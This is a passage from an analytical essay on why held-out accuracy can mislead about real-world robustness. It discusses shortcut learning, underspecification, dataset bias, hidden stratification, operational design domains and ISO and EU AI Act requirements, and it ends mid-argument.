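The better a model did on held-out data, the worse it did in Indiana. A team that chose by held-out score would have picked the worst of the five for a new hospital. The order of the five models in Indiana is uncertain, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia (the 95% interval for the bottom row runs from 0.552 to 0.730). But the gap between held-out and Indiana scores was statistically significant in every row except the first, where knowing the hospital did not help predict the diagnosis.

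A model can use a shortcut even when the intended feature is enough to classify every example correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show this with tasks in which the intended feature always gives the right answer and the shortcut sometimes doesn't. For example, they trained a classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and added a feature that stood in for background colour. The more closely the colour matched the class in training, the more errors the classifier made when they reversed the match. They trace this to geometric and statistical imbalances that the correlation creates in the training data. Roughly, if most cows stand on grass, a classifier can separate most examples by background and needs shape only for the few exceptions. Without these imbalances, the classifiers they studied ignored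 the shortcut.

### Underspecification

Models trained on the same data don't always learn the same shortcut. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about equal held-out performance. They contrast this with cases where a flawed rule scores best on held-out data. For example, surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so any well-trained model will tend to use the marks. When training is underspecified, a sound rule would score as well as a flawed one, and which one the team gets depends on chance details of training.

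Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β (S/N) I − I/D

Here β is the transmission rate, D is the average number of days a person stays infectious, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, and N is the population. At the start nearly everyone can catch it, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. A modeller can therefore estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.2 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days. Both versions fit the early weeks equally well, including any days that the modeller holds out as a test. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and less than 5% in the second.

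To see whether image classifiers behave like this, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. They then tested the copies on images with severe synthetic corruptions and on ObjectNet's photographs.

| Images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
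| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test, and a copy's standard score did not reliably predict its score on any of the corrupted sets. On ObjectNet, which contains real photographs of objects in unfamiliar settings, accuracy varied only about twice as much as on the standard test. The seed therefore affected average accuracy much more on some artificial corruptions than on these photographs. However, a typical pair of copies gave different answers to 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 16% of images in the standard test.

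These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. The lines run through models whose scores differ by tens of points, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models whose scores hardly differ. A team choosing among versions of a model that all score about 99% is also comparing models with nearly equal scores, so the line would predict the same performance for every version.

An unfamiliar camera can have a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, using images from four types of camera. The copies' AUCs varied more on images from a fifth type than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) was unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers also compared the calibration of two copies, or how well each model's stated confidence matched how often it was right. Calibration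 was nearly identical on the four familiar types and clearly different on the fifth, so testing only on the familiar types would not have helped a hospital choose between the two copies.

The same happens with genetic data and with text. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from genes, each using a different selection of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British participants, but their performance on other participants varied widely, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.135. They also trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and the copies' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. But some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a copy's gender associations and American employment statistics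 ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

### How authors come to miss a condition

Dataset authors often collect what is easiest to get, and seldom leave out a condition on purpose. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to guess which of twelve popular image datasets an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance, even though most of the datasets' authors had tried to make them as varied as possible. On images cropped to show only cars, a classifier still picked the right dataset out of five 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. One dataset had mostly side views of cars, another had many racing cars, and in a third other objects often hid part of the car.

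They then trained a car detector on each of six datasets and tested each detector on all six. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100 that is high when a detector ranks real cars above everything else.

| Trained on | Score on its own test | Average score on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| LabelMe | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| SUN09 | 69.8 | 51.9 |
| ImageNet | 60.7 | 49.9 |
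| MSRC | 74.3 | 33.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 100 | 22.2 |

The detector trained on Caltech-101 had a perfect score on its own test but was the worst of the six on other datasets. All six used the same method, so the difference comes from the data. Caltech-101's cars were easy to find because they looked so alike. *Accuracy on the Line* compares different models trained on the same data, so it gives no reason to prefer a model that scores 100 on one dataset over one that scores 62 on another.

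Torralba and Efros list several sources of the problem. Dataset authors favour some kinds of scene, photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways, and labellers use categories differently. For a category such as cars, authors also have to choose examples of what is not a car, and no sample of those can represent everything else in the world. When Torralba and Efros added other datasets' non-cars to the test, performance fell by about 20% on three of the datasets. They add that nobody can measure a dataset's bias directly, because that would mean comparing it with the visual world, and any sample of the visual world is another dataset.

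Their detectors used methods that are now out of date, and modern datasets are thousands of times larger. But in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) found that a modern network could still identify which of three huge collections a web image came from with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% by chance. They concluded that the network had learned something about the content of the images, partly because its accuracy stayed high when they altered colours and added blur or noise.

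Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that much of this result came from a shortcut. The three collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing them to a common size leaves faint traces. They generated 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in the DataComp collection, and networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. Networks given only the traces left by resizing did better (88% to 89%) than networks given the images (84% to 87%). When they grouped the images by content without using the dataset labels, the groups matched the datasets only 47% of the time.

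The 47% probably understates the difference in content, since this kind of grouping finds only the most prominent patterns. A simple classifier trained on the same content features with the dataset labels got 67%, although traces of image size may have helped it. It is therefore unsettled how much the collections differ in content, but the dispute is still a good example of what a test set can miss. Liu and He took a high held-out score as evidence that the network had learned content, and it took an experiment with images from outside the test to show how much that score depended on image size.

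Authors can also overlook a condition that is in their images, because their labels are too coarse to show it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. The label "lung cancer", for example, covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge, and a test scored only on that label can't show that a model misses one of these kinds. On a dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", their model had an AUC of 0.91. After a radiologist relabelled the abnormal images by type, the AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, 0.86 for fractures and 0.76 for worn joints. The original labels were also least reliable for worn joints, marking only 60% of cases as abnormal.

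The dataset for the collapsed-lung detector had no label for chest drains. A radiologist found the weakness by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible, which showed how much lower the AUC was without one. The model's positive findings were correct 60% of the time in patients without a drain, compared with 90% in patients with one.

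The test did contain untreated patients, so anyone who thought to check that subgroup could have found the evidence. But it is hard to know in advance which subgroups to check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that a list of subgroups can include only those its author has thought of, and that new treatments and diseases can make any list out of date.

People studying a dataset sometimes don't know about a property that matters. In *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (2020), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues used an algorithm to group the images in a skin cancer dataset. One group consisted almost entirely of harmless lesions photographed with a colourful patch in view, which made them easy to classify as harmless. The dataset had no labels for the patches, and the researchers hadn't known about them. The model did worst on another group, made up of lesions that doctors had been able to diagnose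 only with a biopsy. An average over both groups mixes very easy cases with the ones on which a doctor would most want help.

### Faces

The best-known study of a group that benchmarks neglected is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Two common benchmarks of the time, IJB-A and Adience, would have hidden much of this gap. *Gender Shades* reports that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. According to the news site Quartz, darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of IJB-A and 7.4% of Adience.

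A group that makes up little of a test set has little effect on the overall score, because the score weights each group by its share. A system that misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and made no other errors would score 98.5% on a test with IJB-A's share of them and 97.4% on one with Adience's. Buolamwini and Gebru revealed the gap by building a new test set balanced by skin type and gender.

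*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a 2019 follow-up audit by Raji and Buolamwini, which found that the companies named in *Gender Shades* had updated their systems and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. Other studies have found similar disparities in systems that recognise individuals or estimate age and emotion. The audits support a hopeful version of this view. The failure was not built into the technology, and the companies reduced it once someone had measured it. However, the improvement is known only for the systems that the auditors retested.

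Some recent facial recognition systems have reported accuracies as high as 99.95%. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, argue that these figures are weak evidence of how well the systems work in policing. Many of the figures come from a benchmark run by NIST, the American standards institute. Its images are mainly police mugshots, and 14% come from webcams at service desks. Images from street cameras can be affected by rain, motion blur, crowds, masks and people not facing the camera. The benchmark searches among up to 12 million faces, while some systems in use search among hundreds of millions, which makes a false match more likely.

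One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite a review of trials by London's Metropolitan Police, in which only 8 of 42 matches could be confirmed as correct. The share of matches that are correct is a different quantity from accuracy. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are on the police's list, and the system recognises all 10 but also raises a false alarm for 0.05% of the others. It will produce about 50 false alarms, so only about one match in six will be correct. The share of correct matches can therefore be low even if the system works as well in the street as in the laboratory.

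Their point about age is stronger. The Metropolitan Police justifies its use of the technology partly with a test by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which did try the system in live settings. But Canmetin and colleagues report that the test included too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12. They don't show that the system fails on young children. It may work well on them, but we can't tell from this test.

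### Whether the argument makes every test worthless

A critic could reply that this reasoning rules out too much. No test contains future images, and each new street scene differs from all earlier ones in many ways. If a score is no evidence about anything missing from the test, it seems to be no evidence about any future case.

The reply is to separate conditions that the test sampled from conditions that are absent from it. The binomial guarantee is about unseen cases, so it covers tomorrow's daytime street scenes if they come from the same source as the test images. D'Amour and colleagues describe it as a contract about a model's average performance on future data from the training distribution. The test images can stand in only for other images that the team might have drawn.

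This also makes it possible to calculate how much a score is worth. Let a be the model's accuracy on the sampled conditions, in the proportions met in use, and let q be the share of use that falls in absent conditions. The accuracy b in those conditions is unknown. The overall accuracy in use is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

and since b can be anything from 0 to 1, the result lies between (1 − q) × a and (1 − q) × a + q. For a model with 99% on the sampled conditions, that means between 98.0% and 99.0% if 1% of use is in absent conditions, between 94.1% and 99.1% if 5% is, and between 69.3% and 99.3% if 30% is. The test is far from worthless when absent conditions are rare, and becomes steadily less informative as they become more common.

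People who put more trust in accuracy will object that b is rarely close to 0. Models trained on photographs usually keep some of their accuracy on other photographs, and the lines from earlier studies suggest how much. This objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from those studies and from a judgement that the new condition resembles the ones they covered, rather than from the test set. The models in the Indiana experiment show how such a judgement can go wrong.

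Deciding which conditions count as absent is harder. An evaluator can't list every difference between a test and the world, so they have to decide which ones matter, and that depends on what the model has learned to use. Someone who assumed that the network in the toy example classified images by shape would have had no reason to test stars in the top left corner. Similarly, a radiologist listing operating conditions would probably not have included the metal tokens that helped a network recognise the hospital, or the inverted colours that distinguished emergency department images from ward images.

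## The view that robustness can be claimed only for stated conditions

Safety engineers accept that nobody can list every difference between a test and the world, but they think a developer should still list the conditions in which a system is meant to work, test it in each of them, keep it out of all others, and make no claims about how it would perform there. Instead of "99% accurate", the developer might claim that the system "finds at least 99% of pedestrians by day, in dry weather, with this camera".

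In *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3*, Ng describes a system for inspecting manufactured goods that was trained on images taken in a factory over one month. When the factory's lighting changed, performance fell. If the developers had recorded the range of brightness in those images and installed a light meter, the model would have done no better under the new lighting, but the factory would have known that the model was working outside the conditions of the test. Ng calls attempts to specify safe operating conditions "nascent", though the car industry has gone further and written standards for doing so.

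### The operational design domain

Engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain, or ODD. The international standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (ISO 34503, 2023) sets out how to describe one. It applies mainly to automated driving at levels 3 and 4. Cars at both levels drive themselves within their ODD, but only a level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. A level 5 car could drive anywhere, so its ODD is unlimited.

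The standard sorts conditions into a hierarchy with three branches. Scenery covers fixed features such as road types, junctions and signs, as well as zones such as school zones and mobile work zones. Environmental conditions include weather, illumination and connectivity. Dynamic elements are other traffic and the vehicle itself.

Each condition needs an objective boundary. One of ISO's examples is a car that can handle only light rain, meaning less than 2.5 mm an hour. Its developer can't just write "rain", because naming a broad condition includes everything under it, even downpours. Similarly, if a zone is part of the ODD, so is everything inside it that the developer hasn't explicitly excluded. A vague description therefore makes the developer responsible for more conditions. By contrast, a condition that nobody thought to include in a dataset has no effect on the score.

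The ODD describes the conditions a system is designed for. ISO has a separate term, target operational domain, for the real conditions where the system will work, and it accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can happen there. Developers therefore have to plan for the car leaving its ODD. They should test the car inside the boundary, while crossing it, and outside it, where the car should, for example, block attempts to switch on automated driving. On the road, the car compares current conditions with its ODD. Near the boundary, it can slow down, prompt a person to take over, or bring itself to a safe stop.

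*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that limiting safety to defined conditions is inadequate, because something must keep the system within them, and by default that is the system itself. Suppose again that a detector is 99% accurate on the conditions in its test, which did not include night, and that 30% of driving is at night. If the car drives at all hours, the detector's accuracy is between 69.3% and 99.3%, as before. If the car refuses every night trip, accuracy is 99%, but the car does only 70% of the driving. If it is meant to refuse night trips but fails to notice the dark on one in ten, about 4% of its driving is in untested conditions, and accuracy is between 94.9% and 99.0%.

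Even an imperfect monitor greatly reduces the uncertainty, but the monitor must also be tested. This testing is easy for darkness, which a light sensor can measure, and much harder for conditions that no sensor measures directly. ISO 34503 doesn't set requirements for monitoring.

### Scenarios that nobody has listed

An ODD such as "city streets by day in dry weather" still contains countless situations. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with dangers that arise even though nothing has broken. For example, a detector with no fault in its software or hardware may still overlook a pedestrian in dark clothing because it isn't good enough for that situation. Engineers call such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and the circumstance that exposes it a triggering condition.

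Developers sort scenarios by whether they know of them and whether the system behaves dangerously in them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink Areas 2 and 3. ISO 21448 covers only road vehicles, but the collapsed-lung detector shows how a scenario can move between areas. The detector's weakness on patients without a chest drain was in Area 3 until a radiologist noticed it. It then moved to Area 2, where a team can improve the model or stop using it on such patients.

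*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.
2. Search systematically for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them.
3. Change the system, or restrict its use, where the risk is too high.
4. Test the known hazardous scenarios.
5. Show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is also acceptable.
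6. After release, check whether the estimate of the risk was right.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the fifth step, the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios, to be the original part of the approach. Nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of, so the evidence has to be statistical. For instance, the developer can drive a large sample of ordinary trips within the ODD and count the unexpected dangerous situations.

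Random sampling within the stated conditions is again a held-out test, with the same guarantee and limits. Safety engineers therefore use both a list of conditions, to set the boundary and direct tests at known dangers, and random sampling, to estimate how much they have missed inside that boundary.

The sampling has to preserve how conditions occur together. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), developers who argue that a scenario is low-risk because it is rare must allow for dependence between scenarios and triggering conditions. Suppose that low sun dazzles a camera 5% of the time and traffic is heavy 10% of the time. If these were independent, they would coincide in 0.5% of driving. But if half the dazzle comes during heavy traffic, because commuters drive when the sun is low, they coincide in 2.5%. A developer who multiplied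 the two percentages would underestimate the exposure by a factor of five.

### Linking safety requirements to data

In 2024, ISO extended its car safety standards to machine learning with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800). The main addition relevant here is a life cycle for datasets. Developers write requirements for the data, design and collect it, analyse how its gaps could affect safety, check it, and maintain it after release.

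*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) singles out as critical a two-way link between each safety requirement and the matching data requirements. For example, if a car must detect pedestrians at dusk in light rain, the matching data requirement might be a minimum number of images of such scenes, taken with the camera that the car will use. An evaluator can then start from the safety requirement, look for those images and discover that there are none, or start from a batch of mislabeled dusk images and find out which safety claims depend on it.

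This improves on a random split, which doesn't show that dusk images are missing. With the link, a team that has no dusk images has a written requirement that its data doesn't meet. But the link helps only with conditions that someone has written down.

### What law and regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets similar requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them.

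The rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life. Developers must declare the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum figure or require a separate figure for each operating condition. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods.

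Neither article binds any developer yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by the new dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Articles 10 and 15 won't apply directly to cars, which have their own safety laws. Lawmakers are to bring those laws into line with the Act's requirements.

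In the United States, the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makes non-binding recommendations for medical devices. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance. The draft's central advice on bias, quoted by the trade news site MedTech Dive, is that manufacturers should start by making sure "the validation data sufficiently represents the intended use (target) population". The draft addresses the risk that a model learns features of one scanner or hospital, as the pneumonia models did, and the risk that it does worse on groups with little data.

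A representative test set can still contain too few examples of some conditions, as in the invented test with only 200 night images. To make a claim about a small group of patients, a manufacturer may have to include more of them than a representative sample would contain, and then weight the results to get the overall average.

### Why mileage doesn't replace a list

A car company might answer that real driving makes lists unnecessary. After millions of miles, its cars will have met all sorts of conditions, including many that no engineer would have listed. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how many miles would be needed to show that such cars are safe. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, the number of miles that a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher is

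n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the company changes the software, because a different system drove the earlier miles.

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has driven 275 million miles and had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on comparable roads. Injury crashes are much more common than deaths, so that distance is enough to estimate their rate fairly precisely. The record would be good evidence that the cars were safer on average where the company used them.

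Suppose several of the cars enter a stretch of freeway that is closed for construction, and none of them hits anything. These failures add nothing to the count of injury crashes, so they don't contradict the record, and the count can't reveal the problem.

Closures may also be too rare to affect an average. If one mile in 100,000 involves a closure, 275 million miles include only 2,750 such miles. Even if the cars made no mistakes in those miles, their failure rate could still be as high as about one in every 900 closure miles, so the total mileage can't replace tests at closures.

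A regulator who knew that the cars failed on freeways could bar them from freeways and let them keep operating on city streets, which would in effect remove freeways from their operational design domain (ODD). A safety engineer would recommend the same for any system that fails in one condition and does well in others. A regulator who knew only the average would have no basis for treating freeways and city streets differently.

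### Objections

The most obvious weakness of this approach is that the people who build the dataset often write the list of conditions too. ISO 34503 leaves the boundary of the ODD to the manufacturer. A team that never thought of glare when collecting images may not think of it when listing conditions either. If the team does know about a weakness, it can draw the boundary to exclude it.

In reply to the first worry, the team doesn't have to write its list from scratch. The standard's taxonomy includes illumination, particles in the air, temporary road structures and mobile work zones, so a team that works through it has to decide about each. Other people can also write lists, and ISO gives the example of a city council that draws up an ODD as part of its requirements when buying a transport service. A team could still draw the boundary conveniently, but a narrow ODD at least states the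 system's limits openly. A buyer who reads "daylight only" knows not to use the system at night, which they couldn't learn from "99% accurate".

These replies work for conditions that someone has thought of, but they wouldn't have helped with the metal tokens or the inverted colours in the X-rays. The safety engineer has only sampling before release and monitoring afterwards to guard against such surprises.

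Critics also point out that the standards rarely specify how safe a system must be. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, gives "one accident per X km" as an example of acceptable risk and leaves the developer to work out X from traffic statistics. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk instead of figures for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios. ISO/PAS 8800, which ISO already lists as due for revision, describes properties that developers can use to argue that a system is safe. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

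According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for one set of detailed requirements, so each project must make its own assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the system is safe enough. Letting each project set its own threshold is reasonable up to a point, since missing a pedestrian matters more than misreading a film review. Developers also have to put the threshold in writing, so outsiders can dispute it. But two developers with equally good systems could set different thresholds, so one system could pass while the other failed.

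Even agreeing on an acceptable risk for the whole car doesn't settle how accurate its detector must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its AI components, which it says isn't the case for level 3 systems. The conversion is difficult because it depends on how errors cluster. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in any one video frame, and the car has ten frames in which to react. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the detector misses the same people in every frame, the chance is one in a hundred, even though its accuracy per frame is still 99%.

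Conditions are harder to state for general-purpose AI models. A developer can restrict a self-driving car to city streets by day, but people use language models for almost anything, in many languages and with documents of every kind. Such a model is like a level 5 car, which has an unlimited operational design domain (ODD), so there is no finite list of conditions to test.

One answer is to make the claim about a particular use instead of the model. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise discharge letters can list the languages, departments, lengths and file formats it expects, test each, and send any other letter to a person. Similarly, Article 10 of the AI Act sets data requirements according to a high-risk system's intended purpose, and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. But few properties of text are as easy to measure as rainfall, so the hospital would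 find it harder than a carmaker to say exactly which conditions its claim covers, or to notice when a letter falls outside them. This answer also doesn't help the developer of a chatbot that accepts any request. On the safety engineer's view, that developer can report how the chatbot did on the tasks tested, but has no basis for a claim about other tasks.

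## Whether accuracy carries over to a new setting

Disagreement over whether to trust held-out scores starts with models used in places their data didn't come from. Miller and colleagues plotted models' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data and found straight lines. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually had higher accuracy on new data too, which supports trusting the scores. But each point on those lines is an average over a whole new dataset, and an average can rise while accuracy on a large part of the dataset falls.

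### Searching for images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, look for such parts with a method they call OODSelect. It has three steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data, with different designs, settings and starting weights, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar data.
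2. Record which examples from the new setting each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of the new examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy have lower accuracy.

In symbols, the search for a subset of S examples is

minimise corr( Φ⁻¹(a), Φ⁻¹(Zs / S) ), with each s_j equal to 0 or 1 and Σ s_j = S

Here a is the list of the models' accuracies on familiar data, and Z is a table with a 1 in row i and column j if model i gets example j right. The entry s_j is 1 if example j belongs to the subset, and S is the chosen subset size, so Zs/S is each model's accuracy on the subset. Φ⁻¹ is the probit scale from before, and corr is the Pearson correlation. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the researchers let each s_j take any value between 0 and 1, add a penalty λ(S − Σ s_j)² for missing the chosen size, and improve s in small steps, much as in training a neural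 network.

Their most striking result comes from chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from an institution that none of the four covers. The correlation between the models' accuracy on the familiar collections and their accuracy on all the new X-rays was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the new X-rays, it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the familiar collections tended to be less accurate on the subset. The appendix gives −0.46 for a subset of that size, with a standard error of 0.14, so the strength of the inverse relation is uncertain. The correlation was −0.99 on a subset of 30,000 and disappeared at 60,000.

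The overall relation is strongly positive, even though it is negative on 77% of the images, because models differ more on the other 23%. If one model is a point less accurate than another on the 77% and ten points more accurate on the 23%, its overall accuracy is about one and a half points higher (−0.77 + 2.3).

The pattern varies widely between datasets. The table lists the largest subset on which Salaudeen and colleagues still count the relation as inverse, meaning a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The last column uses only the rank order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it.

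| New setting | Examples | Correlation on all | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new institution | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic online comments, other groups | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, first new hospital | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, second new hospital | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
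| Wildlife photographs, new location | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Object photographs, new collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

For the sketches, the subset is only 6% of the data, and the models still rank on it in roughly the same order as on familiar images. The same goes for the second tumour hospital. Those two rows are therefore poor evidence of an inverse relation, while the comments and X-rays are much better evidence. In one version of the paper's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging. In the conference proceedings, they write only that it "can be" one, which fits these results better.

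### Does the search create the effect?

Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets because better models did worse on them. One objection is that anyone who searches tens of thousands of images for such a pattern will find it.

Their main reply is that they searched with 60% of the models, chose the method's settings with another 20%, and computed the final correlations on the last 20%. The pattern held in that last group, which would not be expected if the search had merely picked up chance errors in the first. It also held, though more weakly, when the two groups had entirely different designs, for example one type of network for the search and another for the test.

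They also compared their subsets with others of the same size. Random subsets of the X-rays had about the same positive correlation as the full set, so small size alone doesn't produce the effect. On the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero. Picking the images that looked least like the training data didn't produce the effect either.

These replies address chance well, but labelling errors less well. In a yes-or-no task, a wrong label counts against every model that gives the right answer. On a random set of mislabelled images, a model that is truly right 90% of the time will score 10%, and one that is right 80% of the time will score 20%, so the better model scores lower even if neither uses a shortcut. The comparison with the most-misclassified images doesn't rule this out, because those are images that nearly every model gets wrong, and they would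 not include a mislabelled image that only the better models "fail".

Most of the 55,000 X-rays are very unlikely to have wrong labels, but the negative correlation doesn't require that. An image that every model gets right raises all the scores on the subset equally, so it has almost no effect on the correlation. The search can therefore enlarge an inverse subset by adding images on which the models barely differ. If better models did worse on 10,000 images and all models did equally well on the other 45,000, the correlation over the 55,000 would still be strongly negative.

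In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data", where the percentages are the sizes of the subsets. A negative correlation across hundreds of models shows that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tend to have lower accuracy on the subset. It doesn't show that the top model comes last, that better models do worse on every image in the subset, or how much accuracy differs between models. Two models with 80% and 90% on familiar data could have 70.2% and 70.1% on the subset, and the team would lose almost nothing by choosing the second.

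It is also hard to tell which patients are affected. The proportion of normal X-rays is 39% in the subset and 38% in the full set, and the proportion with certain conditions of the lung lining is 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set. These differences are too small for a doctor to use to decide whose X-rays to keep away from the model.

### Curved and inverse relations

Other researchers found inverse relations earlier, and some of their work helps explain the cause. *Deconstructing Distributions* (Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) tracks how the chance of a right answer on each image changes as models become more accurate overall. It rises for most images but falls for some. One photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Only the more accurate models recognise the ball, and this causes some of them to give an answer other than "Dalmatian".

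Kaplun and colleagues collected 1,000 such images into a set called CIFAR-10-Neg. Among standard CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on this set fell as accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test rose, with a 20% improvement on the test accompanied by a drop of nearly 20% on the new set. They say that ambiguous or wrong labels explain some such images but not all, and that their set has few labelling errors. This result also shows that the loss can be large, which the X-ray correlations do not show.

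*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides for detecting cancer, using all the images from a new hospital, not a selection. The researchers took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained many versions with a penalty that made them rely on different features. Within most of the ten networks, accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy at the familiar ones rose. In some plots, it rose before falling, as if training had gone past the best point for the new hospital.

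When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions with ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. The points formed a vertical band, with similar scores at familiar hospitals and different ones at the new hospital. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed inverse relations by comparing too narrow a range of models. One study they criticise tuned all its models for accuracy in the familiar setting, got 98% to 99% from every method, and reported no correlation with performance in new settings. It could not have found a trade-off because its tuning had already discarded any model that was more robust but less accurate in the familiar setting, and a team that considers only candidates above 99% discards such models too.

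Their explanation is that a model can improve on familiar data by adding a shortcut. A simple version of their mathematical argument makes the trade-off visible. Suppose a model has to predict a number

y = x + ε

where x is a reliable feature and ε is noise with variance 1. A model that uses only x has a mean squared error of 1 in every setting. Now give it a second feature

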